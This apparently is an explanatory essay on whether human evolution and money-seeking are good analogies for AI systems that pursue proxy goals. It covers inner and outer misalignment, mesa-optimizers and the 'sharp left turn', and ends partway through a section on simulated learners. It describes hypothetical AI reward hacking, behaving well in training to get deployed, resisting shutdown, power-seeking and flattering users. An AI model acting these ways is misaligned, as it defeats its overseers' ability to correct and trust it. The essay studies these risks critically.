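# Human evolution and money-seeking as analogies for AI systems that pursue proxy rewards

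## The two comparisons and the terms they need

Writers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) use human evolution and money-seeking as analogies for one way AI training could go wrong. A system might come to pursue something that only went along with success in training. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people also pursue sex without wanting children, and hundreds of millions use contraception. Similarly, some people keep accumulating money, which is useful for what it buys, long after they have more than they will ever spend. A *proxy* is something that an agent pursues, or that a person measures, in place of what ultimately matters, because the two usually go together.

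People routinely separate sex from reproduction. Of the 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 in 2021, 874 million were using modern methods of contraception, according to the World Health Organization's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2025). Many of them want children at some point and are spacing births, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people give up reproduction altogether.

Pointless accumulation is harder to establish, because someone who earns more than she spends may have good reasons. Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard* mentions retirement, emergencies and heirs. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues tried to remove such reasons in the laboratory experiments of *Overearning*, in which participants earned chocolates by listening to a harsh noise. According to HuffPost, those who earned chocolates at the higher rate predicted that they could eat 3.75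 on average, but earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. Participants on the lower rate listened for about as long, which fits the researchers' explanation that people work until they feel tired, whether or not they have enough. However, the experiments used chocolate rather than money, and people can carry on with a task without wanting what it produces. *When enough is not enough* examines the desire for wealth more directly. Its survey of 297 people suggested that greedier people overearn more because the pursuit of wealth matters more to them, and that they mind the work just as much as others do.

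### What selection and training act on

Natural selection makes heritable traits more or less common according to how well their carriers reproduce. A gene that leads its carriers to leave more surviving copies of it will spread. Some of those copies sit in relatives, so an individual's own children are only part of the count. The fuller measure is *inclusive fitness*, which Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, describe as capturing how individuals affect the transmission of their genes through their own reproduction and that of their genetic relatives. Effects on a relative count in proportion to relatedness, r, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Selection favours a costly act when

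br > c

where c is the number of offspring that the act costs the individual and b the number that it adds for the relative. An act that costs one offspring and gives a relative three more passes the test for a sibling (1.5 is greater than 1) and fails it for a cousin (0.375).

Wild and West say that selection leads organisms to appear "as if" they were designed to maximize fitness. The words "as if" are important because a bird can feed its young without any concept of fitness. It has *drives*, which are inborn motivations, such as hunger, that evolved through selection. Biologists still disagree about which measure of fitness to use. Fromhage and colleagues want to replace the one Wild and West use with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds in the costs and benefits that an individual receives from others. Wild and West reply that the objections rest on a misunderstanding. The comparison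 with AI can use either measure, since a person who wants food or company isn't trying to maximize either one.

The AI systems in question are neural networks, programs of many connected nodes in which numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. Developers do not write the weights by hand. They choose a *training objective*, a quantity such as prediction error or reward, and an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce or increase it. The usual algorithm is gradient descent. It measures the error L that the network makes on some examples with its present weights θ, works out in which direction a change of weights would raise the error fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

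θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ), the gradient, is the direction of steepest increase, and η sets the size of the step. A training run repeats this many times. General-purpose systems first learn patterns from large amounts of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning among the techniques developers apply afterwards. In reinforcement learning the objective is *reward*, a number that scores the system's behaviour, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

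Natural selection and gradient descent both act on results. A gene spreads because of what its carriers do, and a weight changes because of what the network outputs. The goals of an animal or a network, if it has any, affect these processes only through its behaviour.

### Two ways for a cleaning robot to fail

Suppose a company wants clean houses and trains a robot by rewarding it whenever its cameras show no mess. The robot may learn to close its cameras, an example that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats from earlier work by Amodei and colleagues. The fault lies in the reward function, the rule that assigns reward. This is *reward misspecification*, also called outer misalignment, in which the training objective fails to capture what the designers want. Closing the cameras is an instance of *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly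 on the training objective in a way the designers did not intend.

Even if the company repairs the reward function so that it measures cleanliness perfectly, the robot may learn a different goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a robot whose goal is to maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. As long as the floor is the easiest place to find dust, this robot cleans well and earns high reward. If it later comes across a potted plant whose soil is a quicker source, it vacuums the soil. The reward function was correct, but the robot's *learned goal*, the goal it actually pursues, was to collect dust. A trained system shows *inner misalignment* when it pursues a goal other than its training objective, which can happen even if the objective was well chosen.

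The potted plant is a small case of *distribution shift*, a change between the situations that shaped a system and those it later meets. Before the shift, wanting clean floors and wanting dust in the bag lead to the same behaviour and reward, so the reward doesn't favour either goal during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's weights can perform equally well in training and behave differently afterwards, and that the network's built-in biases and chance determine which one training produces.

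They also produced the effect in a simple grid game. The agent gained reward for collecting apples and lost it for colliding with monsters, while shields gave protection but no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, and the agent concentrated on shields. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. More varied training removed this failure. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

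*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both faults at once. Its designers specify the goal imperfectly, and the system then generalizes badly from what they specified. In it, Bengio and colleagues use "goal misspecification" where others use "reward misspecification", and their closest term to "inner misalignment" is "goal misgeneralisation".

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the inner and outer terms, and they gave inner alignment a narrower meaning than it often has now. For them an optimizer is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing for anything; the person who designed it did the optimizing. Gradient descent is an optimizer too, and in this role they call it the *base optimizer*.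 If it produces a network that itself carries out such a search, that network is a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word that they gloss as "below"), and the objective it searches by is its mesa-objective. In simplified notation, with B for the base objective, M for the mesa-objective and π for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), training looks for

the weights θ that maximize B(π(θ)), where π(θ) is the policy that maximizes M(π, θ).

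B scores the policy. Nothing in the first line scores M directly, so M can differ from B wherever the difference does not show in training.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a given network runs a search of this kind, and Shah and colleagues do not require one. Their definition requires only that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting but behaves there in a way that fits some other goal. The system need not represent a goal internally or have any "desire" to pursue it. The grid agent therefore meets the definition whether or not it is a mesa-optimizer, and it is a case of inner misalignment in the broad sense.

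### Two meanings of "proxy reward"

The phrase "proxy reward" can refer to either side of this distinction. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a proxy reward function is an approximation that designers use in training. It approximates the true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences and is too complex to write down exactly. Hubinger and colleagues use "proxy alignment" for something that training produces, a learned goal that stands in for the reward. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, distinguishes the two as "problems with proxies" and "problems with search". They also need different remedies, since a better reward function would have stopped the robot from closing its cameras but would not have prevented the failure in the potted plant example.

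Money can illustrate both meanings, which makes it a confusing example. Carlsmith mentions railway builders who were paid by the mile and so had an incentive to lay unnecessary track. The payment rule is a misspecified reward, and the builders respond to exactly what it rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives an AI counterpart, in which a system rewarded for making money on the stock market might earn the most reward through illegal manipulation. The paper also describes resources as a possible learned goal. Many tasks require a system to acquire resources, so training could keep reinforcing the pursuit of resources even if no reward function includes them.

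The human parallel to that second possibility is a person who first wants money as a means to other things and later wants it for its own sake. Philosophers call the first kind of goal *instrumental* and the second *terminal*, and the change from instrumental to terminal is called *intrinsification*. A badly designed bonus scheme is not evidence that intrinsification happens, because the employee may care only about what the bonus will buy. The AI counterpart of an employee who works only for the bonus is a *reward-seeking* system, which pursues reward or a good grade as such and does the task as a means to it.

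### The comparisons side by side

Set out against AI training, the money case in its learned-goal form and the evolution case look like this:

| | Evolution | Money | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping process | Natural selection changes genes over many generations | Learning changes one brain within one life | Gradient descent changes weights over a training run |
| What it selects or reinforces | Genes whose effects raise inclusive fitness | Earning and saving that bring food, comfort, safety or esteem | Behaviour that scores well on the training objective |
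| What the agent comes to want | Food, sex, status, company | Money itself | Possibly a learned goal that went along with a good score |
| What changes later | Contraception separates sex from reproduction | Further money buys little that the person needs or will use | The system meets situations unlike those in training |

The two processes in the first row are very different, though the table makes them look alike. In the evolution column, selection changes which genes are common without any individual learning anything, and those genes build brains that already have drives. The money column describes *within-lifetime learning*, which is change in one brain from experience. This learning starts with unlearned drives such as hunger, which a child has before she learns what money is.

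Evolution had no designer whose aim could differ from the reward function, so it can illustrate only inner misalignment. Carlsmith imagines a designer who wants agents that pass on their genes, runs a process like evolution, and might still get agents with other motives. In the money column, the training objective is hard to define. Inclusive fitness has a mathematical definition, but "comfort, safety or esteem" is a loose description of whatever made earning worth repeating. A critic can fairly ask whether a rich person who keeps earning has lost sight of those things or is still getting them.

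### What an analogy can be used for

The simplest use of an analogy is to illustrate an idea. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution largely this way, calling it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and saying that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. An illustration succeeds if the reader understands the idea, even if the biology turns out to be messier.

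In their parenthesis, they also claim that human evolution is an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by giving one sound case of it. If selection for inclusive fitness produced people who plan and act for the sake of other things, then a process that scores only results can produce an agent that does not aim at what the process scored. Whether people really depart from fitness in the way the analogy assumes therefore matters here, though it did not for illustration. Even if they do, the proof does not establish whether gradient descent ever does the same to a neural network.

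Some arguments depend on the analogy to show how often, or how probably, training will produce a goal other than its objective. Human evolution is a single case, so it is very weak evidence for this. After describing the evolution example, Carlsmith calls the frequency of such problems "an open empirical question". The money comparison at least offers many separate learners, and their outcomes vary, with greedier people overearning more than others. But a rate among humans would apply to AI systems only if the two learned in sufficiently similar ways.

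The analogy also needs that similarity if it is to help explain why a proxy takes hold and which proxy it will be. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that proxies such as food are easier for a brain to pursue than distant effects on reproduction, and that the same might be true in machine learning. They also note that evolution specifies a brain only indirectly, through DNA, whereas gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. An explanation that depends on how little DNA can specify would fail for neural networks trained in the usual way, but one that depends on the difficulty of working out distant consequences might still hold.

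## The argument from evolution to misaligned AI

Some writers go beyond using human evolution to illustrate inner misalignment. They argue from it that future AI systems will probably be misaligned. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection pushed hard on one quantity, inclusive fitness.
2. The human minds it produced do not aim at inclusive fitness.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that led to this result.
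4. So trained AI systems will probably not aim at their training objective.
5. The gap between their goals and that objective will matter a great deal once the systems are powerful.

Biologists and psychologists can investigate whether selection favoured one quantity and whether people aim at it. The inference that AI systems will probably also have unintended goals needs separate support, because human evolution is a single case and a different process from AI training. Even if AI systems do have unintended goals, those goals may be close enough to the intended ones that little harm follows.

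### From a possible mismatch to a near-certain one

Hubinger and colleagues gave the most cautious version in 2019. They write that most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and only follow rules of behaviour that evolution has already selected. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, which lets people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. But people place little explicit value on how common their gene variants are in the population, so when they do something new to pursue their own goals, the result can be very bad for their fitness. Hubinger and colleagues give a decision not to have children as "a possible example".

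For AI, the paper relies on a hypothetical maze. Suppose every door in the training mazes is red, and an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rule that gave 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for a door or for the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call a system *pseudo-aligned* if its objective matches the training objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere. They claim only that pseudo-alignment could occur in advanced systems, and they say the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers at all are "very poorly understood".

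Three years later, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a much stronger claim. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) predicts that at some point an AI system will become highly capable far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering. He thinks its alignment will not carry over with its abilities. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn", and evolution is his "central analogy" for it. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not reason about fitness. Humans can, but they still don't eat for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms.

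Soares also gives a reason that doesn't depend on apes. Systems can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different training tasks, so very different systems tend to develop similar abilities. He compares this to a well that systems slide into. The goal a system uses those abilities to pursue is a "free parameter", because nothing of similar strength pulls it towards what the designers want. In his example, a fictional company trains its systems to accept being switched off, and this works until a system becomes far more capable. That system then stops accepting it, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal.

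Good test results beforehand would not reassure him. He notes that chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this hardly makes a cleverer chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of fitness. He admits that his prediction is hard to check in time, because people already have most of the advance evidence he expects. The first commenter on his post asks why a system could not learn to do excellent science well before it learned to pursue goals coherently. If it could, people might get a lot of help from such systems before any sharp left turn. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, presents the opposite argument, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, although its author ends up mostly pessimistic.

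The third version is chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the chapter gives two reasons why a selection process yields unexpected motives. One is chance, which helps explain oddities such as the peacock's tail. The other is that selection shapes behaviour only indirectly. It led people to seek out energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar, and people later invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Developers likewise can't insert a wish to be helpful, so they reward outputs that people approve of. A powerful system might then drug people to make them express happiness, or want something as remote from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will almost certainly fail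 to produce drives that stay aligned outside training.

Their online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, uses squirrels to explain the indirect shaping. A squirrel that hid nuts in order to pass on its genes would have to understand how winter, food and mating connect. Its ancestors had to survive winters without a brain capable of that, so selection favoured those with a simple urge to hoard. They argue that gradient descent also tends to strengthen whatever most easily improves behaviour straight away, and they suspect that chatbots flatter their users because of such an urge. They add that any method of "growing" a superintelligence will probably run into complications, even a method with no parallel in biology, but the examples of squirrels and sugar can't be evidence for that claim.

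All three versions use much the same human example, but their conclusions grow stronger, from "this can happen" to "this will happen by default" to "this is almost certain". The added confidence must come from the later writers' beliefs about learning, such as Soares's claim that abilities converge but goals do not.

### What one case can prove

Take any learning process that rewards some quantity X. It is easy to run together four claims about it:

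- The trained system need not want X.
- The trained system cannot want X.
- Unless its designers take special care, the trained system will probably fail badly at X.
- A trained system that wants something close to X will still bring about plenty of X.

A woman can understand inclusive fitness, know that donating eggs would raise hers, and still have no interest in doing so. One such case is enough to prove that a system selected for X need not want X.

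Humans are also a counterexample to the claim that a trained system cannot want what it was trained for. In the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob Cannell, who regards humans as a great alignment success, points to men who go to extraordinary lengths to father children by sperm donation. Some do it for little or no pay, and some have committed serious crimes to do it. His opponent, who writes as TechneMarke, agrees that a few such people probably aim at fitness. So evolution doesn't support the idea that alignment is impossible.

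The argument's fourth premise requires the claim that failure is probable, and a human example doesn't do much to support that claim. The probability depends on the learning algorithm, the data, the reward and the precautions that developers take. Soares can defend a high probability by describing the kind of training he expects, but someone who expects a different kind can accept everything he says about apes and still choose a low one.

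Even the weakest claim assumes that evolution selected for some X. During the dialogue, TechneMarke comes to doubt that evolution has a utility function, meaning a score for outcomes that it tries to raise, because evolution does not plan. TechneMarke still keeps the argument, because a process selected "really hard for X" and the optimizer it built tries to do Y. Gradient descent does not plan either, so the comparison still holds.

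It is also unclear which quantity selection rewarded. The history of life so far would look the same whether it was copies of DNA molecules or copies of genetic information in any medium. If people one day moved their minds and genomes onto computers, they would leave no copies of their DNA but perhaps a great many copies of their genetic information. Cannell prefers to judge by the size of the human population, which is evidence about how badly things have gone but not about what individual people aim at.

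### Whether the human case adds anything

Some critics accept that AI systems may acquire unintended goals but think the human case adds almost nothing to the reasons for expecting it. Training constrains what a system does in the training situations, but not what it does in other situations. In the critics' view, anyone who understands the red doors example already knows this and should not be surprised that people care about things besides their genes.

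The critics can also argue that the opposite observation would seem more alarming. If people cared only about preserving their genes, then by analogy an AI system might care only about preserving its weights, which would give it a strong reason to resist retraining. Some of what selection did produce is reassuring. It worked against people who set themselves on fire, and people now have a firm desire not to burn, which remains reliable in surroundings their ancestors never saw.

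This second point depends on how evolution is mapped onto AI training. If fitness corresponds to the training score, then people who wanted only fitness would correspond to reward-seeking systems, which have no inner misalignment but may still be dangerous. The argument's fourth premise is therefore not a measure of danger, because a system can be harmless even if it misses its training objective, and can be dangerous if it pursues a bad objective exactly as trained.

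The best reply to the critics is that the red-door example shows only that several goals fit the training data, not which goal a real process will find. Humans are evidence against the optimistic view that learners favour simple goals and that the rewarded quantity is usually the simplest goal that fits. Inclusive fitness has a short definition, yet selection did not instil it as a goal. This reply has less force against someone who doesn't hold that view, or who thinks a goal is simple only for a mind that already has the concepts to express it.

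Carlsmith uses evolution to illustrate his reasons to expect proxies, but those reasons do not depend on the analogy. A proxy may be simpler than the training objective and so easier to learn. It may also give faster feedback. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player leaves a level by finding keys, which takes a long series of correct steps. An agent that earns reward only for leaving almost never gets any, so it helps to reward it for reaching sights it can't predict well, which is something like curiosity. The game is good evidence that proxies help learning, but because the developers added this proxy themselves, it is weaker evidence that a network will form one unprompted.

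Carlsmith's other reason is that many different goals would lead a system that understands its own situation to behave well in training as a means to being deployed, while few goals involve valuing the good behaviour itself. But he also notes that the systems that perform best might be those that care about the criterion for its own sake, and that developers might learn to search for inputs that expose a bad goal or to identify a network's goals from its internal states.

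He also mentions a simulation by Ackley and Littman, which he knows from another writer's description. Agents evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators, and they became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave. Selection hardly acted against this apparent pursuit of a proxy, because starving after the last chance to reproduce reduces an agent's fitness little or not at all. The closest parallel in AI would be behaviour that the training process never scores.

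### Which similarities carry the inference

Philosophers have tried to say when a likeness between two things supports a conclusion about one of them. Counting similarities does not work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. Among swans, the relation "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

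Mary Hesse distinguished the "horizontal" relations of an analogy, which are similarities between the two domains, from the "vertical" relations between features within one domain. She required a good analogy to have observable similarities, a causal connection within the familiar domain, and no sign that the other domain lacks the familiar one's essential properties or causes. The encyclopedia calls these conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin used a dozen properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity to predict, correctly, that metal points would attract lightning, even though he knew of no cause linking those properties to the attraction. Paul Bartha's later account requires a clear connection in the familiar case between the known similarities and the feature in question, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new case.

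Selection for fitness produced people who want things other than fitness. One explanation is that selection acts only on results, and several motives had much the same results in ancestral conditions. Gradient descent also acts only on results, so this explanation also applies to AI. It supports the claim that trained systems may want something other than what they were trained to pursue, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

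Another explanation is that no ancestral animal could represent fitness when its drives took shape. This is the point of the squirrel story, and it may not apply to AI. By the time developers reward a general-purpose AI system for being helpful, its earlier training may well have given it a concept of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence built by gradient descent will quite likely pass through a stage of shallow drives and inherit the results. Soares would add that humans eventually acquired the concept of fitness and kept their old desires. However, humans acquired the concept late, so their case is weak evidence about a mind that had it before its goals formed.

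A third possible difference is the speed of feedback. An action's effect on fitness may take a generation to appear, whereas a developer can score a chatbot's answer in seconds. When an AI system manages a project over months, feedback takes longer and the parallel with evolution is closer. Critics raise other differences too, including that each modern brain learns from scratch in modern surroundings.

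In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, the defender of the analogy concedes that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences affect the lessons he draws. By Bartha's standard, he would have to show this for each difference by checking whether the explanation of the human case still holds given that difference. The commenter below Soares's post argues that any method that succeeds in aligning AI will exploit some way in which AI training is unlike evolution, so we can't use the human example alone to tell good proposals from bad ones.

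The encyclopedia also notes that people who call a hypothesis plausible may mean that it deserves investigation or that it has a certain probability. The evolution analogy is easily enough to show that the hypothesis of misaligned AI deserves investigation, but estimating its probability takes some arithmetic.

### How far one case should move a probability

Let H be the hypothesis that AI training usually produces systems with goals other than their training objective. Suppose that a reader gives H a probability of 30% before she considers evolution. If H is true, she thinks there was a 0.9 chance that selection would produce minds that do not aim at fitness. If H is false, she puts that chance at 0.5. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Bayes' rule gives her new probability:

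(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 44%

Now suppose she thinks there is an even chance that evolution is simply irrelevant to AI training. In that event the human outcome was equally likely whether or not H is true, say 0.7 either way. Averaging the two possibilities turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.5 into 0.6:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

The result depends heavily on how likely the human case would be if H were false. A reader who already expected selection to leave motives open might use 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the first calculation, which would give about 33%, barely above her starting point. To reach 79%, she would have to use 0.1, which means believing that if AI training usually instils its objective, natural selection would almost certainly have done so too. Few people who have thought about the differences between the two would say that. She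 also cannot repeat the update for each of the billions of people alive, because they share one evolutionary history.

### Why the gap would matter

A system that wants something close to X may produce plenty of X while its options are limited. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became a big one when people invented fast food. The defender in *The Standard Analogy* similarly says that parental love has become less closely tied to fitness in industrial societies, as parents gained other ways to put their children's well-being first. How large the gap has become in humans is disputed.

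The argument needs a further step to show that misaligned AI would harm others. According to AI Frontiers' summary, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to people who destroy orangutan habitat, most of whom have nothing against orangutans and want the land for something else. Carlsmith argues that a capable planner with a bad objective has an incentive to acquire power, because power helps with a wide range of objectives. He says he does not infer power-seeking in AI from power-seeking in humans.

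The strength of that incentive depends on the goal. A system whose goal covers only the next few minutes gains little from power that takes months to build. Carlsmith warns, though, that a very capable system could do a lot of harm even in a short time. He also expects companies to want systems that pursue long-term aims, such as running factories or managing scientific experiments, and he thinks training on long sequences of steps will tend to produce systems that plan far ahead.

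## Why natural selection builds drives instead of a wish for offspring

Natural selection gave people hunger and lust but no wish to spread their genes. Whether this example is relevant to AI depends partly on why. If the reason is a peculiarity of DNA, it has little to do with neural networks, but AI developers should expect the same difficulty if it would arise in any process that shapes a mind of limited ability. In *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (2026), the economist Lionel Page leans towards the second explanation. Page imagines evolution as a designer, while warning that it has no purposes of its own, and argues that AI engineers are working on a closely related problem.

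A designer can't list the right response to every situation, because real environments contain far too many. Characters in old video games rely on roughly this kind of list, and they get stuck when something happens that nobody anticipated. The designer could instead give the agent the ultimate goal and leave it to work out the rest, but an animal would then have to estimate how every possible action affects its reproduction, which Page calls "absurdly demanding".

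A drive is a compromise between fixed behaviour and a wish for offspring. Hunger motivates an animal to eat without prescribing particular movements or requiring it to know why food matters. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. No gene codes for that behaviour, but genes make the person hungry, and the person then works out how to get food.

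### The obstacles to a built-in wish

Genes can build a receptor on the tongue that responds to sugar and connect it to circuits that make the animal want more of what it has just eaten. A wish for descendants seems much harder to build, because the brain would need a concept of descendants before it had learned anything. The wish would also be of little use unless the animal knew what leads to having descendants.

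In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) compare grammar with nutrition. People seem to be born with a limited knowledge of grammar, and a couple of dozen pages can describe the basics fairly completely. What scientists know about nutrition would fill thousands of pages, and would probably still guide people less well than their tastes do. If some people like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour whichever strength of liking works best, however complicated the effects of carrots on the body. To build in knowledge of vitamin A, mutation and selection would have to search a vastly larger space of possible brains.

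An animal can't easily learn from experience which actions raise its fitness either, because the results come late and there are few of them. Its count of surviving offspring may not be complete until after its death, and inclusive fitness also depends on what happens to its relatives. Suppose that one diet adds 0.01 children to the average lifetime compared with another, and that the number of children has a standard deviation of 2. If a researcher compares n lives on each diet, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

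√(2²/n + 2²/n) = √(8/n)

For the true difference to equal two standard errors, √(8/n) must be 0.005, so the researcher would have to follow n = 320,000 people on each diet throughout their lives. A person choosing what to eat has only her own life to learn from, but taste gives her feedback in seconds.

Selection can still favour an inherited taste for the better diet, because nobody has to detect the difference. If people have two surviving children on average, the taste gives an advantage of 0.5% per generation. In the simplest model of a large population, it would spread from 1% of people to 99% in about 1,800 generations, or 46,000 years.

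Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a simpler case. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual tries each option once and commits to whichever did better, tossing a coin if they tie. She ends up with B, the worse option, a third of the time, a mistake that someone born with a taste for A avoids. The learner's choice yields about 1.56 offspring on average and the inborn taste 1.67, so after 20 generations the lineage with the taste would be about four times as large as the learner's.

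The example assumes that A stays better throughout. Where conditions change quickly, an individual often knows things that no inherited taste could reflect, such as where food is this week. Robson and Robalino therefore expect genes to fix how much an animal values various outcomes, and the animal to learn how to get them. Robson had already argued in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001) that individuals whose values reflect expected offspring can adapt rapidly to unknown odds.

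Working out the consequences of a choice also takes a lot of information and brainpower. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and the chance varies with the partner's age, health and other visible features. An animal that wanted only descendants would need estimates like these for every choice, and a brain that could process them. Human brains already use an unusual amount of energy, and babies' large heads make childbirth more dangerous.

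### Executing adaptations

An *adaptation* is an inherited feature, such as an eye or a taste for sugar, that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that biologists should explain behaviour by adaptations rather than by its effect on present fitness. Selection shaped an animal's genes before the animal was conceived. If its behaviour helps it reproduce now, other than by chance, that is because its surroundings still resemble those of its ancestors in the ways its adaptations depend on.

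Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against a common habit in biology of looking at present behaviour and asking how it maximizes fitness. They quote Robin Dunbar, who suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species comes from one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". They think this way of talking confuses the supposed goal of evolution with the goal of the organism, which is easy to do because selection and some brain mechanisms both work by feedback. An animal can have a brain mechanism for seeking warmth because its warmth-seeking ancestors left more descendants, even though nothing in its brain refers to descendants.

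People who write about AI often meet this view in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Read the Sequences). Its title comes from a phrase Tooby and Cosmides used in 1992. Yudkowsky compares an organism to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw even though its designer wanted it to turn screws. The purpose was in the designer's mind, and the screwdriver is only a piece of metal with a certain shape.

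The two descriptions can be compatible, since one can explain how an organism works and the other why it works that way, but they predict different behaviour once the organism's expectations are corrected. A critic can object that an organism might maximize its expected fitness by executing adaptations, just as a chess program maximizes its chances of winning by executing instructions, and do badly only when its expectations are out of date. But a person who wanted only to spread her genes would lose interest in cake on learning that it harmed her chances, whereas people who learn such things still want the cake.

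### When a wish for offspring would be enough

Samuelson and Swinkels ask why people place value on anything besides descendants, since descendants are all that selection counts. In their model, an agent makes a single choice, such as whether to eat some food. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and it has probability p if she eats and q if she doesn't. She gets an imperfect signal about each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same fixed rule. Success is worth 1 to her and failure 0, and the act of eating is worth y whatever happens afterwards. If δ is her estimate of p minus her estimate of q, she eats when

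y + δ > 0

With y = 0, she values eating only as a means to success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of y that gives her the best chance of success satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

When she is exactly undecided, eating and not eating should in fact be equally good on average. An agent with accurate estimates and y = 0 already meets this condition, so someone who fully understood the causes and probabilities in her world would do best with descendants as her only goal. If an agent's estimates are wrong when she is undecided, a liking or dislike for eating itself can correct the error.

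In one example, q is always 1/3 and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent sees p exactly, but her signal about q is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and she treats it as accurate. When y = 0 and she is undecided, p averages 1/2, so eating is actually better by 1/6 on average. The best value of y is 1/3. She succeeds 50% of the time without the taste for eating and about 52.5% of the time with it. An agent who knew both probabilities would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the taste recovers a little under half of the success she loses by not knowing q.

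She would not need the taste if she knew that q was always 1/3. But if q varies across the situations she faces, and she must use one rule for all of them, no rule makes y = 0 best in more than one situation. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule for everything is unrealistic, but their argument only requires that people's ways of drawing inferences be crude compared with the variety of situations they face.

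The model implies that how much people enjoy an act depends on how badly they would otherwise misjudge it, not just on how important it is. People who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need to enjoy courtship. The model could also explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of death and usually gives no warning, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. Someone who wrongly thinks the mushroom is safe will usually find out and stop, but someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe may keep crossing it until a snake kills her. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful against snakes.

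Samuelson and Swinkels's model explains why selection would add a taste for food to a wish for offspring, but not why that wish is missing. Its agent always places a positive value on success, and they note that she would do strictly worse otherwise. The wish's absence has to be explained by the difficulty of building the concept into a newborn brain and the shortage of results to learn from.

### Simulated learners that do better with other goals

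In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar idea with simulated learners. They kept the reward that an agent learns from separate from the fitness by which they judged it. For each candidate reward function r, they let agents live out their lives in randomly drawn environments and counted the food they ate. The best reward function is

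r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a life lived with reward r, and F(h) is its fitness. The candidates included functions that rewarded only eating, so by definition the best one could not do worse than those. The experiments tested whether it would do better, and what else it would reward.

In the first experiment, an agent moved around a 6 × 6 grid with boxes in two of the corners. Closed boxes held food, but once the agent opened a box, the food escaped unless the agent ate it at the next step. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one for agents that lived 10,000 steps gave high reward for having just eaten, as expected. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having a box half open, and slightly negative reward in its other hungry states.

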